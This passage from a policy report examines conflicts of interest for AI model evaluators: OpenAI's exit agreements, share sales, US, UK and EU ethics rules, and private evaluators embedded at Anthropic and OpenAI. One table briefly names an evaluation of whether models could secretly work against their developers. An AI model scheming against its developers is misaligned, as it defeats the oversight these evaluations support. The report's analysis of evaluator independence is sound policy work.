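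Her account is a good reason not to assume the agreements silenced every evaluator who signed one. But readers of a test report couldn't know which evaluators felt free to criticise OpenAI, and the secrecy clause stopped evaluators from telling them about the promise. An evaluator who owns ordinary shares can at least disclose them and let readers judge.

### Could the terms bind someone in government?

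*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the exit agreements. It listed former OpenAI staff who had moved into policy and testing, including Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. The article did not establish that either had signed, and Piper thought OpenAI had probably released anyone on the list who had signed. The article asked people who were free of the terms to say so publicly, which would make others' silence more informative.

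The article initially described the agreement's ban on interfering with OpenAI's business relationships as covering almost anything that made the company less valuable, which would include much regulation, but Hilton thought the ban was only meant to stop people from stealing those relationships. The separate disparagement clause covered derogatory statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A tester could argue that she wrote her report to inform the government, even if it harmed OpenAI's reputation. But the clause had no exception for true statements, so a cautious tester might still have worried about it.

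Under US law, the promise very probably could not have stopped a federal official from reporting a test result. No court appears to have decided such a case, but there are three strong arguments against enforcement:

- The government never signed the agreement, so it could publish the finding under its own name. OpenAI could at most have sued the tester personally.
- In *Town of Newton v. Rumery* (1987), the Supreme Court explained that a promise is unenforceable if enforcing it would harm the public interest more than it would serve the interest in keeping agreements. The public has a strong interest in honest results from a government tester.
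- Contract law is mostly state law, and the Constitution limits the use of state law to obstruct federal officials in their duties.

A federal appeals court applied the *Rumery* test to a similar promise in *Overbey v. Mayor of Baltimore* (2019). Baltimore had agreed to pay a woman $63,000 to settle a case over alleged police abuse, then withheld half because she discussed the case online after promising not to. The court refused to enforce the promise. The case is only a partial precedent for OpenAI, a private company, because the woman was giving up her First Amendment rights against a public body.

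These arguments protect the tester's official work, but they would help her much less if she wrote a critical blog post in her own time or after leaving the government.

They also would not have secured her units, because OpenAI could exclude her from a sale without going to court. Offering her a place in the sale in return for a milder report would have been bribery. Excluding her as punishment might have broken 18 U.S.C. § 372, which makes it a crime to conspire to injure a federal officer's property because the officer lawfully performed their duties. But a technical employee may not count as an "officer", and the company's motive would have been hard to prove because the contract gave it complete discretion.

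A government ethics office could have kept her away from OpenAI's models. Section 208 would normally have required this while she held the units. Her promise not to criticise OpenAI would have remained after she sold them. The one-year rule on former employers might have expired by then, but the same regulation lets an official ask for a ruling on any other circumstance that could raise doubts about her impartiality. The ethics office would first have had to learn of the promise, which she had agreed to keep secret.

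### Share sales since 2024

OpenAI changed its rules on share sales in June 2024. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), current and former staff would have the same sales limit, and former employees at competitors could join the official offers. The company also promised not to force buybacks and to rewrite its documents accordingly. Current staff would still come first if people wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy.

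That priority could matter in the next sale, in December 2024, when SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of the $2 billion in eligible stock. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*, reported that current employees could each sell up to $10 million, while former employees could count on selling only $2 million. A former employee with $5 million in vested stock might therefore have had to keep $3 million of it. Sellers also had to have received their stock more than two years earlier, so someone who moved to an oversight body after 18 months would have had to wait to sell.

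Later sales were larger. In August 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) described plans for a sale that included former employees. In October, more than 600 people sold a total of $6.6 billion in stock in that sale, with a limit of $30 million each, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. In August 2026, OpenAI itself bought shares from current and former staff at a company valuation of $852 billion, according to CTech.

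Former staff can therefore sell far more easily than in 2023, but until OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, it decides when to hold a sale and on what terms. OpenAI's current equity agreements are not public, so outsiders can't check whether it rewrote every clause as promised. Coxon criticized the whole industry in 2026 while he still owned OpenAI shares, which is modest evidence that former staff now feel freer to speak.

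### Terms at other AI companies

There is little public evidence about exit terms at other AI companies. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. It said it was removing them and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Google and Meta are publicly traded, so their employees can normally sell vested shares without asking the company to arrange a buyer.

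SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had terms closer to OpenAI's. TechCrunch reported in 2024 that SpaceX could exclude people from share sales for breaking company policies and could buy back their vested shares within six months of their leaving. It is unclear whether those terms have ever applied to staff who came from xAI.

### Whistleblower protection under SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Under the Act, frontier developers may not use contracts to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers, or retaliate against those who do. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk,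 or that the company has broken the Act. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate. A safety researcher at OpenAI could therefore probably report such a danger to CAISI. If the company cancelled her shares in response, she could sue. If she showed that her report had contributed to the decision, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have cancelled the shares anyway.

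SB 53 would have helped Kokotajlo little, because he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI publicly and the law does not protect public criticism. It also protects "employees", and it is unclear whether that includes people who speak up after resigning. A government tester who publishes a damaging finding about her former company is not reporting as its employee, so she would have to rely on the general limits on enforcing private contracts against officials.

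## Ian Hogarth and the rules in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, owned shares in Anthropic when the UK government chose him in June 2023 to chair the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. He sold them at their value in the month he took the job. No criminal statute like § 208 required the sale, and he agreed the terms with his department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant. British and EU officials who own AI shares mostly depend on similar case-by-case decisions by their managers.

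### What Hogarth owned and sold

Hogarth had founded the concert service Songkick and the venture capital firm Plural, through which he had reportedly invested in more than 40 start-ups, according to ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK's new leader for AI safety?*. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government announced his appointment and promised that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT) or tools to make them safe.

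The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, lists four investments directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Only Anthropic was clearly a frontier developer of general-purpose models. Stability AI was best known for its image generator, Conjecture worked on AI safety, and Lakera sold security tools for AI applications. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold a stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although the department considered it out of scope. He kept his Stability AI shares but arranged to receive no personal gain from them.

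The department fixed the sale price at the shares' June 2023 value so that Hogarth could not profit from any rise in their value after his appointment. Suppose the researcher from the earlier examples had joined the institute in April 2026, when Anthropic's share price was $25.9136, and sold her 18,000 shares on the same terms at the November listing. She would have received $466,445 for shares worth $1,494,000, and the buyer would have gained the other $1,027,555.

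This method removes any reason to delay a sale in the hope of a higher price. It works less well if the price falls, because few buyers would pay the old price. Hogarth may have kept his Stability AI shares because of this, since the company ran into financial trouble after his appointment, but his reason is not recorded in the register.

Hogarth probably gave up a large gain by selling his stake in Anthropic. Investors had reportedly valued the company at about $4 billion in spring 2023, compared with about $1.5 trillion at its listing. Even after dilution from the shares Anthropic issued in between, the stake would have been worth dozens of times as much if he had kept it.

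Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass on confidential information from the role. He continued to work at Plural but recused himself from its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope, and agreed to have no direct economic interest in those companies except as a "minority passive investor" in a fund. It isn't clear whether a general partner at Plural could count as passive in Plural's own funds. In the US, § 208 would have treated the firm's interests as his own, so he would have needed a waiver to work on many matters that affected its AI investments.

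### What the register leaves out

The register doesn't give the size of any stake, the buyers or the dates of the sales. The buyers' identities matter because the price was fixed, so any later gain went to them. If a friend or business partner had bought the Anthropic shares, Hogarth would still have had a reason to want the company to do well. There is no evidence that this happened, but the public can't rule it out.

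The dates matter because the taskforce was soon dealing with the companies he had invested in. AI developers had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models, and the UK hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023. If Hogarth still owned Anthropic shares then, the fixed price would have prevented his work from affecting what he received for them only if he and the department had already agreed on that price.

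The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published the register on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after Hogarth started. Until then the public had little more than the general promise in the announcement. *Outside the system* (Byline Times, October 2023) asked about conflicts of interest among the rest of the taskforce, and quoted the taskforce's first progress report, which gave a general assurance about all appointments.

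The register, last updated in February 2025, gives 9 December 2025 as the end of his term. But the AI Security Institute's website still listed him as chair in June 2026. If ministers extended his appointment, the published account of his interests was well out of date by then.

### The rules for the institute's staff

The institute is part of the department, so its researchers are civil servants. Section 4.3 of the Civil Service Management Code allows civil servants to own shares unless their work requires limits. They must declare any shares whose value they could influence through their job, and follow their department's instructions about keeping or selling them. They may not take part in decisions that could affect the value of their investments. The duty to declare dates back to at least 1962, when a minister told Parliament that an official who dealt with a business in which he had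 an interest had to tell the head of his department (Hansard, 1962).

The UK government's *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service* sets out the current procedure. Candidates must declare relevant shares before the department offers them a job. They must also declare the relevant interests of close family and close friends, as far as they can be expected to know them. This requirement covers parents, siblings and adult children, whose shares fall outside § 208.

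Her line manager then decides whether each interest creates an actual, potential or perceived conflict. A conflict is actual if an existing interest could impair her judgement, and perceived if a reasonable person could think so. The department must remove an actual conflict, for instance by changing her duties, keeping her out of a decision or having her sell the shares. It can allow a potential or perceived conflict with safeguards such as closer monitoring. The manager should consider how the decision would look to the public and, ideally, ask a colleague to check it. If they can't agree, the question can go to the permanent secretary.

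A UK official who hides her shares may face disciplinary action, whereas in the United States she could go to prison under § 208 for working on a matter that affected them. Bribery and insider dealing are crimes in the UK too, but a tester who committed neither but failed to declare her Anthropic shares would normally risk only her job.

The British system can adapt to an unusual case without fitting it into a statute. Its weakness is that the manager who judges the conflict may be the person who most needs the researcher's help. An American agency faces the same temptation when it grants a waiver, but it must give a copy to anyone who asks. British departments have to publish the relevant interests of their board members and the paid outside jobs of senior civil servants, but not what a model tester owns.

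Several of the institute's leaders have worked at AI companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Under these rules, the public would not normally learn whether they had shares in those companies when they joined the institute, or what their managers decided about any shares they had.

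The same checks apply to people on secondment, who work for the government while another organisation still employs them. Unlike § 209, the guidance doesn't ban outside pay, so a secondee's Anthropic shares could perhaps keep vesting if the company agreed. But her employment would create the same conflict as it would for someone working at CAISI while on leave from the company, and the institute would have to exclude her from work on Claude.

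### Outside advisers

Direct ministerial appointees such as Hogarth follow a separate code for board members of public bodies. Under the UK government's *Non-executive board member declaration of interests process*, board members should generally declare all their financial interests. If they use a blind trust, in which someone else manages the investments without telling them what it holds, they should declare that the trust exists.

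Declaring interests to a department doesn't make them public. Matt Clifford, a venture capitalist who advised the prime minister on AI, had investments in nearly 500 technology companies, according to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*. The news site obtained the list of his investments through a freedom of information request after the department refused to publish it in full. The department had earlier told the site that Clifford had declared every relevant interest and was selling those within the scope of his duties, according to Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*. A UK government list of his holdings marks his stake in Faculty as fully sold and includes a fund run by Plural, Hogarth's firm.

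Clifford also had a role at the institute, as vice chair of its external advisory board, according to ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026). Clifford chaired ARIA, a government agency that funds research. Its register omits personal shareholdings, although members have disclosed them to the agency.

In September 2026, Matt Clifford announced that he would resign as chair of ARIA because of his new job managing international affairs at Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, had called holding both roles a "clear conflict of interest", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. At the government's request, he agreed to stay until 6 November, with safeguards. Selling AI shares on appointment doesn't stop an adviser from later joining an AI company and receiving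 new shares.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act created a panel of independent experts to help the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The panel can formally warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, and its members may evaluate models, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. *Article 68* of the Act requires members to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models.

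*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) defines independence mainly through employment and contracts. During the two-year term, an expert may not be employed by a provider or have a contract with one if that could affect her independence. This rules out a researcher on leave from Anthropic, whether or not her shares are still vesting. The article on independence does not expressly ban owning shares, but experts must declare anything that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant interests of close family, and update the declaration when circumstances change. The AI Office can dismiss an expert who breaks these rules.

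The declaration form attached to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) requires applicants to report any investment worth more than €10,000 in a company active in the field, or one that gives them at least 5% of the votes. At $1.15 to the euro, €10,000 is about 139 Anthropic shares at the listing price. Reporting an investment doesn't disqualify anyone. If the Commission finds a conflict, it can reject the applicant or appoint her with restrictions, such as excluding her from certain meetings, drafting work or votes.

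The ban on contracts could cause more trouble than the question about shares. A researcher who has left Anthropic may still have a confidentiality agreement with the company. Under the regulation, a contract matters only if it could affect her independence, but the call leaves out this condition, so a literal reading would exclude most former employees of AI companies. The Commission evidently reads the ban more narrowly, because the panel includes Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, according to CNAS's *Dr. Miles Brundage*. A lifelong promise not to criticise a provider, like the one OpenAI used until 2024, would be a much better reason to exclude someone.

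The Commission appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* also lists a Jacob Hilton from the UK, very likely the former OpenAI employee who discussed the company's exit agreements online. Each member's declaration of interests is public, so anyone can check what Brundage and Hilton reported. Under the British rules, the public can't do the same for the institute's testers.

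Critics disagreed about how strict the Commission should be. Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties wanted it to eliminate industry influence, and argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that Europe already funds enough excellent academics to fill an impartial panel. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, published in Tech Policy Press, replied, in effect, that the best AI researchers often have some link to industry, and that this is acceptable if enough members have none and the panel is impartial as a group.

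The second argument is stronger for a panel of 60 than for a small testing team. A formal warning needs at least 31 votes, so the panel can issue one without the vote of a member who owns Anthropic shares. The argument is weaker when one or two members carry out an evaluation, because the others may have no independent way to check the result. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring the Commission to consider conflicts of interest when it assigns tasks.

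These rules cover only the panel. In June 2026, four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke its appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe as AI envoy, partly because he chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which has large interests in AI (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission*).

### Staff of the AI Office

The AI Office's employees follow the EU Staff Regulations, whose conflict-of-interest rules also cover temporary and contract staff. Before the Commission hires them, candidates must report any personal interest that could impair their independence. Employees must stay out of matters that affect such an interest and tell the Commission about the conflict.

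Article 11a is stricter than the rules for the panel. An official may not keep or acquire an interest in a company that her institution regulates or deals with if the interest is large enough to impair her independence. The article gives no figure, so the Commission has to judge each case. A breach can lead to disciplinary action, including dismissal.

Officials also need permission to accept outside payments, unless the payment is for work they did before their appointment. Shares that vested before a researcher left Anthropic would normally fall under this exception. Units that vested during her EU service because she was still an Anthropic employee would be much harder to justify.

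### A researcher with 18,000 shares

Suppose the researcher who leaves Anthropic at the end of November 2026 with 18,000 vested shares joins a British or EU body instead of CAISI. The table shows how each body would probably treat her.

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU scientific panel | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she declares the shares | Before a job offer | With her application | Before recruitment |
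| Can she test Claude while she owns them? | No | Only if the Commission finds no conflict | No |
| Must she sell? | If her department tells her to | Not automatically, but the Commission could reject her | Very probably |
| Is her declaration public? | Not normally | Yes | Not normally |
| Main penalty for hiding them | Disciplinary action | Dismissal from the panel | Disciplinary action |

The lock-up would delay a sale in Europe as it would in the US. Under the schedule described earlier, she could still hold 9,900 shares until 17 May 2027. The British guidance sets no 90-day deadline, so her manager could give her other work until then. Once she had sold everything, the institute could let her test Claude immediately if it was satisfied that her past employment raised no further problem. At CAISI she would need an authorisation until the end of November 2027 because of the one-year rule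 on former employers.

An arrangement like Hogarth's might shorten the wait. A recruit could agree to keep only what her shares were worth on the day she joined and give any later gain to charity. She would then have no reason to hope for a higher price, although a fall would still cost her money. A British department could decide whether that was good enough, but in the United States she would still have a disqualifying interest under § 208.

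### Tax on a forced sale

The British guidance lists selling shares as a remedy but does not address the resulting tax. The EU's rules for the panel leave the taxation of capital gains to national law. Neither system therefore has an equivalent of the American certificate of divestiture, and any relief would have to come from general tax rules.

In the earlier example, she received her shares at $83 and sold them at $122.18, for a gain of $705,240. At the UK's top capital gains rate of 24%, she would owe about $169,000, before a small annual allowance. She might owe nothing in the UK if she had just moved there after at least ten years abroad, because such new residents can claim relief on foreign gains during their first four years, whether or not anyone ordered them to sell. If she were an American citizen, the US would still tax the gain, and she couldn't apply for a certificate of divestiture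 because she would not work for the US government.

An AI Office employee's salary is exempt from national income tax, but the exemption doesn't cover profit from selling shares. The tax on that profit depends on which country treats the employee as a tax resident, so two colleagues who had to sell identical stakes could pay very different amounts.

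## METR and other private evaluators and auditors

The researcher who leaves Anthropic at the end of November 2026 could keep her 18,000 shares and join METR, a nonprofit evaluator, instead of a government institute. No ethics statute would then require her to sell the shares or bar her from evaluating Claude, because § 208 doesn't cover the staff of private organisations. METR's policy and its agreement with Anthropic would determine whether she can test Claude.

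If CAISI paid METR to test Claude, § 208 would still not apply to METR's staff, because they would be employees of a contractor. Federal procurement rules deal with contractors' conflicts mainly at the level of the organisation, for instance by discouraging agencies from hiring a company to evaluate its own product. A separate rule makes contractors screen individual staff for personal financial conflicts, but it covers only staff who help an agency buy goods or services, which model testers normally don't do. CAISI could write a ban on shareholdings into the contract. Without one, if a CAISI employee and a METR employee ran the same test while owning the same number of Anthropic shares, only the CAISI employee would risk prosecution.

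The ban on outside pay in § 209 doesn't apply to METR's staff either. Anthropic could let her shares keep vesting while she worked at METR, or pay her for her 30,000 unvested units when she left the company, without either of them needing the Justice Department's reasoning about the Tech Force. Continued vesting would greatly reduce her financial loss from moving, but Anthropic would still be paying one of METR's testers.

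### Staff shares and company money

In a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, METR promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and to disclose any that remain in its reports on companies. The summary links to a fuller version but doesn't mention shares. Going by the summary alone, METR could ask the researcher to sell her shares, keep her off Anthropic work, or let her test Claude and disclose her stake. Disclosure would warn readers, but she could still lose money if her report damaged Anthropic. Barnes, METR's founder, sold all of her own OpenAI equity in 2023.

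Apollo Research, a London-based evaluator that studies whether models deceive their developers, has published a more specific rule. It recuses anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The rule as published has no minimum, so even 180 shares would disqualify the researcher. But it wouldn't require her to sell them, and it mentions only the company under evaluation. She could apparently test an OpenAI model while owning Anthropic shares, whereas a federal ethics official would first have to consider how the result might affect Anthropic.

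METR and Apollo disagree about taking money from the companies they evaluate. METR accepts none, although it uses a large amount of free model access. Apollo generally asks for a market-rate fee, arguing that established industries pay their evaluators fairly. It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Apollo's clients can still hire someone else next time. METR avoids that problem, but a company that disliked its findings could withdraw the free access.

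A third organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), promotes auditing and develops standards for it. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched it in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, reports that AVERI accepts free model credits from frontier developers but no cash.

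It is less clear how AVERI treats shares owned by its staff. The risk is smaller than at METR because a think tank that writes about auditing is less likely to publish a finding that moves one company's share price. Some risk remains because a strict audit standard would impose costs on the same few frontier companies.

Some of the people who write such standards would also have to meet them. Chris Painter, METR's president, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on third-party assessment published to coincide with AVERI's launch. Evaluators know best which rules are workable, but they also have an interest in rules that their own organisations can meet.

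### A nonprofit that depends on donated shares

A nonprofit evaluator can have a conflict of interest even if none of its employees owns shares. Suppose an Anthropic employee donates 100,000 shares in the company, worth $8.3 million at the listing price, and the nonprofit keeps them as a reserve. If one of its reports lowers the share price by 10%, the nonprofit loses $830,000, enough to pay a $200,000 salary for more than four years. Every employee whose job depends on that reserve has some reason to hope the report is favorable to Anthropic.

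Selling the shares on arrival removes that stake, but the nonprofit may be counting on more gifts. If donors have promised another 200,000 shares over the next two years, the same 10% fall would make those gifts worth $1.66 million less. The donors might also take offence at the report and give nothing, which would cost the nonprofit the full $16.6 million. Readers of the next report would find this pressure from donors harder to detect, because a fall in the share price is public but a donor who loses interest need not explain why.

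Under § 208, a part-time government adviser who also worked for this nonprofit would have to treat its Anthropic shares as her own interest. The nonprofit's other staff have no such duty unless their employer imposes one.

METR has tightened its rule on donations from AI company employees. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts came to less than half of its funding. METR now states in *Why donate?* that it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The phrase "at the direction of" should also cover grants that an employee recommends from a donor-advised fund.

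The stricter rule excludes some of METR's most likely supporters. METR announced in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is roughly 0.3% of the $23 billion that, by TechCrunch's estimate, Anthropic's employees may already have pledged to charity. By refusing donations from these employees, METR also avoids the shares with which Anthropic matches their gifts, which would amount to company money.

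METR needs donations partly because AI companies offer staff shares. Barnes wrote that METR competes directly with those companies for staff and that fundraising limits its hiring to some degree. METR could replace the researcher's $2,490,000 in forfeited units with about 3.5% of the $71 million, but it could not do this for many people, since 28 such payments would use nearly all the money.

Some money tied to AI shares can still reach METR. Its rule refers to employees, so read literally it would allow a gift from Jacob Coxon, who has left the industry and promised the value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations. METR also accepts money from pooled funds and from donors who follow the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations. That fund's main backer is Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first large funding round. An investor's fortune can depend on Anthropic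 as much as an employee's. The conflict is weaker if METR has many unrelated donors, which outsiders could judge if METR published how much each one gave.

AVERI, by contrast, has accepted donations from AI company employees. They gave part of the $7.5 million it raised, and in Brundage's words they "know where the bodies are buried", The Decoder reported. Employees who fund stricter audits may be reducing the value of their own shares, which is some evidence that their support is sincere. But AVERI will presumably want to raise money again, and a proposal that would badly hurt its donors' companies could make that harder.

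### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work on their premises with access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). NPR noted that evaluators have no uniform set of rules and negotiate from a weak position.

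Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's arrangements as of 15 October. Zvi's critical commentary, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, covers the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November.

| Company | Evaluator | Work | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with access close to an employee's; Anthropic can't veto findings |
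| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Anthropic pays; limited access at first |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two published reports |
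| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within an agreed scope |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Monitoring training by analysing the inside of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The negotiations were mostly about confidentiality. Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators might take confidential information to a rival, and at first they wanted considerable control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*. The parties discussed having company staff observe the evaluators and barring anyone inside one company from working at another at the same time. Such a bar would limit the flow of information but would not change an evaluator's financial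 interests.

These accounts mention no limit on evaluators' shareholdings. OpenAI has said that evaluators should disclose their conflicts, which is weaker than requiring them to sell their shares or stay off the assessment. Unless the contracts set stricter rules, whether a shareholder can work on an assessment depends on the evaluator's own policy. Under Apollo's policy, nobody with OpenAI equity should work on the OpenAI assessment.

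Apollo's rule may also matter for its board. Apollo Research lists as a director Daniel Kokotajlo, who kept his OpenAI equity after refusing to sign the company's exit agreement. If he still owns any, he should stay out of board decisions about the assessment, such as how to respond if OpenAI asks for redactions. His public criticism of OpenAI makes it unlikely that he would protect the company for money, but he should be recused anyway because a recusal rule is easier to trust if it doesn't depend on what people think of the person.

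Shares are a minor concern in Faculty's case compared with Accenture's business with Anthropic. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If Faculty published a damaging report, Accenture could lose far more than any tester's shares are worth. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet even if all of Faculty's staff sold their AI shares.

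Zvi mainly objects that the OpenAI agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of the projects covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said this structure made it easy for the company to hide things. If they are right, a rule on shareholdings would improve these assessments only slightly, because OpenAI could still hide information from evaluators who own no shares.

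### Shares in the evaluator

An evaluator's staff may also own shares in the evaluator itself. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and it offers recruits equity packages (*We're hiring*). Those shares should become more valuable if Apollo wins more work, and frontier AI companies are among its most important potential customers. An Apollo tester who sold all their OpenAI shares could therefore still gain financially from keeping OpenAI satisfied.

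OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to a report by The Information that Zvi relays. An employee with 0.1% of Goodfire's shares would have received about $5 million before tax from a sale at that price. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders value their independence, but OpenAI could make another offer, so an employee who wanted the money would have a reason not to antagonise a possible buyer.

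Apollo's published rule on financial interests covers stakes in the company under evaluation, so it doesn't clearly address this problem. Apollo's ban on investments from companies it evaluates removes one cause. Apollo could also limit the share of its revenue that comes from any one AI company, since a tester has less to fear from losing a client that provides 5% of its revenue than one that provides half.

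### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR's team with the inspectors whom bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits the team's office space and company laptops better than it fits the ethics rules. Examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, generally may not own shares in commercial banks. A senior examiner who leaves government must also wait a year before working for a bank she examined. No equivalent law applies to the six METR researchers.

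Insider trading law applies to private evaluators. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November, and an embedded evaluator may learn of a serious safety problem weeks before investors do. If she sold her shares because of that knowledge, in breach of her duty to keep it confidential, she could be prosecuted.

Embedding therefore makes divestiture harder. If the researcher in the running example joined METR in December 2026 and immediately began working in Anthropic's offices, the lock-up would prevent her from selling 9,900 of her shares until as late as 17 May 2027. By then she might have inside information that barred her from selling. She could adopt a 10b5-1 trading plan before joining the team, but she would remain a shareholder during the assessment.

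It would be simpler for METR to keep her off the Anthropic team until she had sold all her Anthropic shares. METR could send her to OpenAI instead, but OpenAI might object to showing its largest training run to a recent Anthropic employee who still owned Anthropic shares. METR lists only about 25 technical staff besides its leaders, and six of its people are already at Anthropic, so it would be a noticeable loss if even one recruit couldn't work at either company.

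### Independence rules in state law

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. The attorney general could revoke a designation if a material change compromised the organisation's independence from the AI industry. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 deals with independent audits of frontier developers.

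For a former researcher with shares, it matters a great deal whether independence is assessed for the auditing organisation or for each person on the team. SB 813's revocation test concerned the organisation. One employee with 18,000 Anthropic shares might not compromise the independence of a body with 50 staff, but she could if she led the Anthropic audit. A register like AB 1405's helps the public identify the auditor, but it doesn't reveal her shares unless the registration form requires that information.

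The table applies some possible rules to her, assuming she left Anthropic at the end of November 2026.

| Rule | While she owns 18,000 Anthropic shares | After she has sold them |
|---|---|---|
| The auditing organisation may not own shares in the company | She can join the audit, unless the law counts her shares as the organisation's | She can join |
| Nobody on the audit team may own shares in the company | She can't join | She can join |
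| Nobody on the team may have worked for the company in the past year | She can't join | She can join from December 2027 |
| The auditor must disclose its team's financial interests | She can join if the report discloses her shares | She can join |

American rules for auditors of company accounts combine several of these. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 2-01, an accounting firm is not independent if anyone on the audit team, or an immediate family member, directly owns shares in the client. Unlike § 208's regulations, the rule has no exemption for small direct holdings. A client's former employee may join the accounting firm but must not help audit any period in which she worked for the client.

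If a state copied this rule for AI audits, the researcher could not help audit Anthropic's safety practices for 2026, but she could audit those for 2027 once she had sold her shares. A cut-off by period works less well for models than for accounts, because a Claude model released in 2027 may rely on training methods she developed in 2026, and she would then be judging her own work. A state could address this by barring her from auditing any system she had helped to build, whenever the company released it.

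A strict rule on shares is less of a problem in accounting, where thousands of qualified people have never worked for the client, than in AI, where few people outside the frontier companies know how to train a frontier model. A ban on shareholdings is still reasonable because former employees can sell their shares, but a permanent ban on former employees would be much harder to justify, since they can't change where they used to work.

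### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect and remove directors, eventually a majority of the board. The researcher could not become a trustee while she kept her 18,000 shares, and a waiver like David Sacks's would defeat the purpose of having trustees with no stake in the company.

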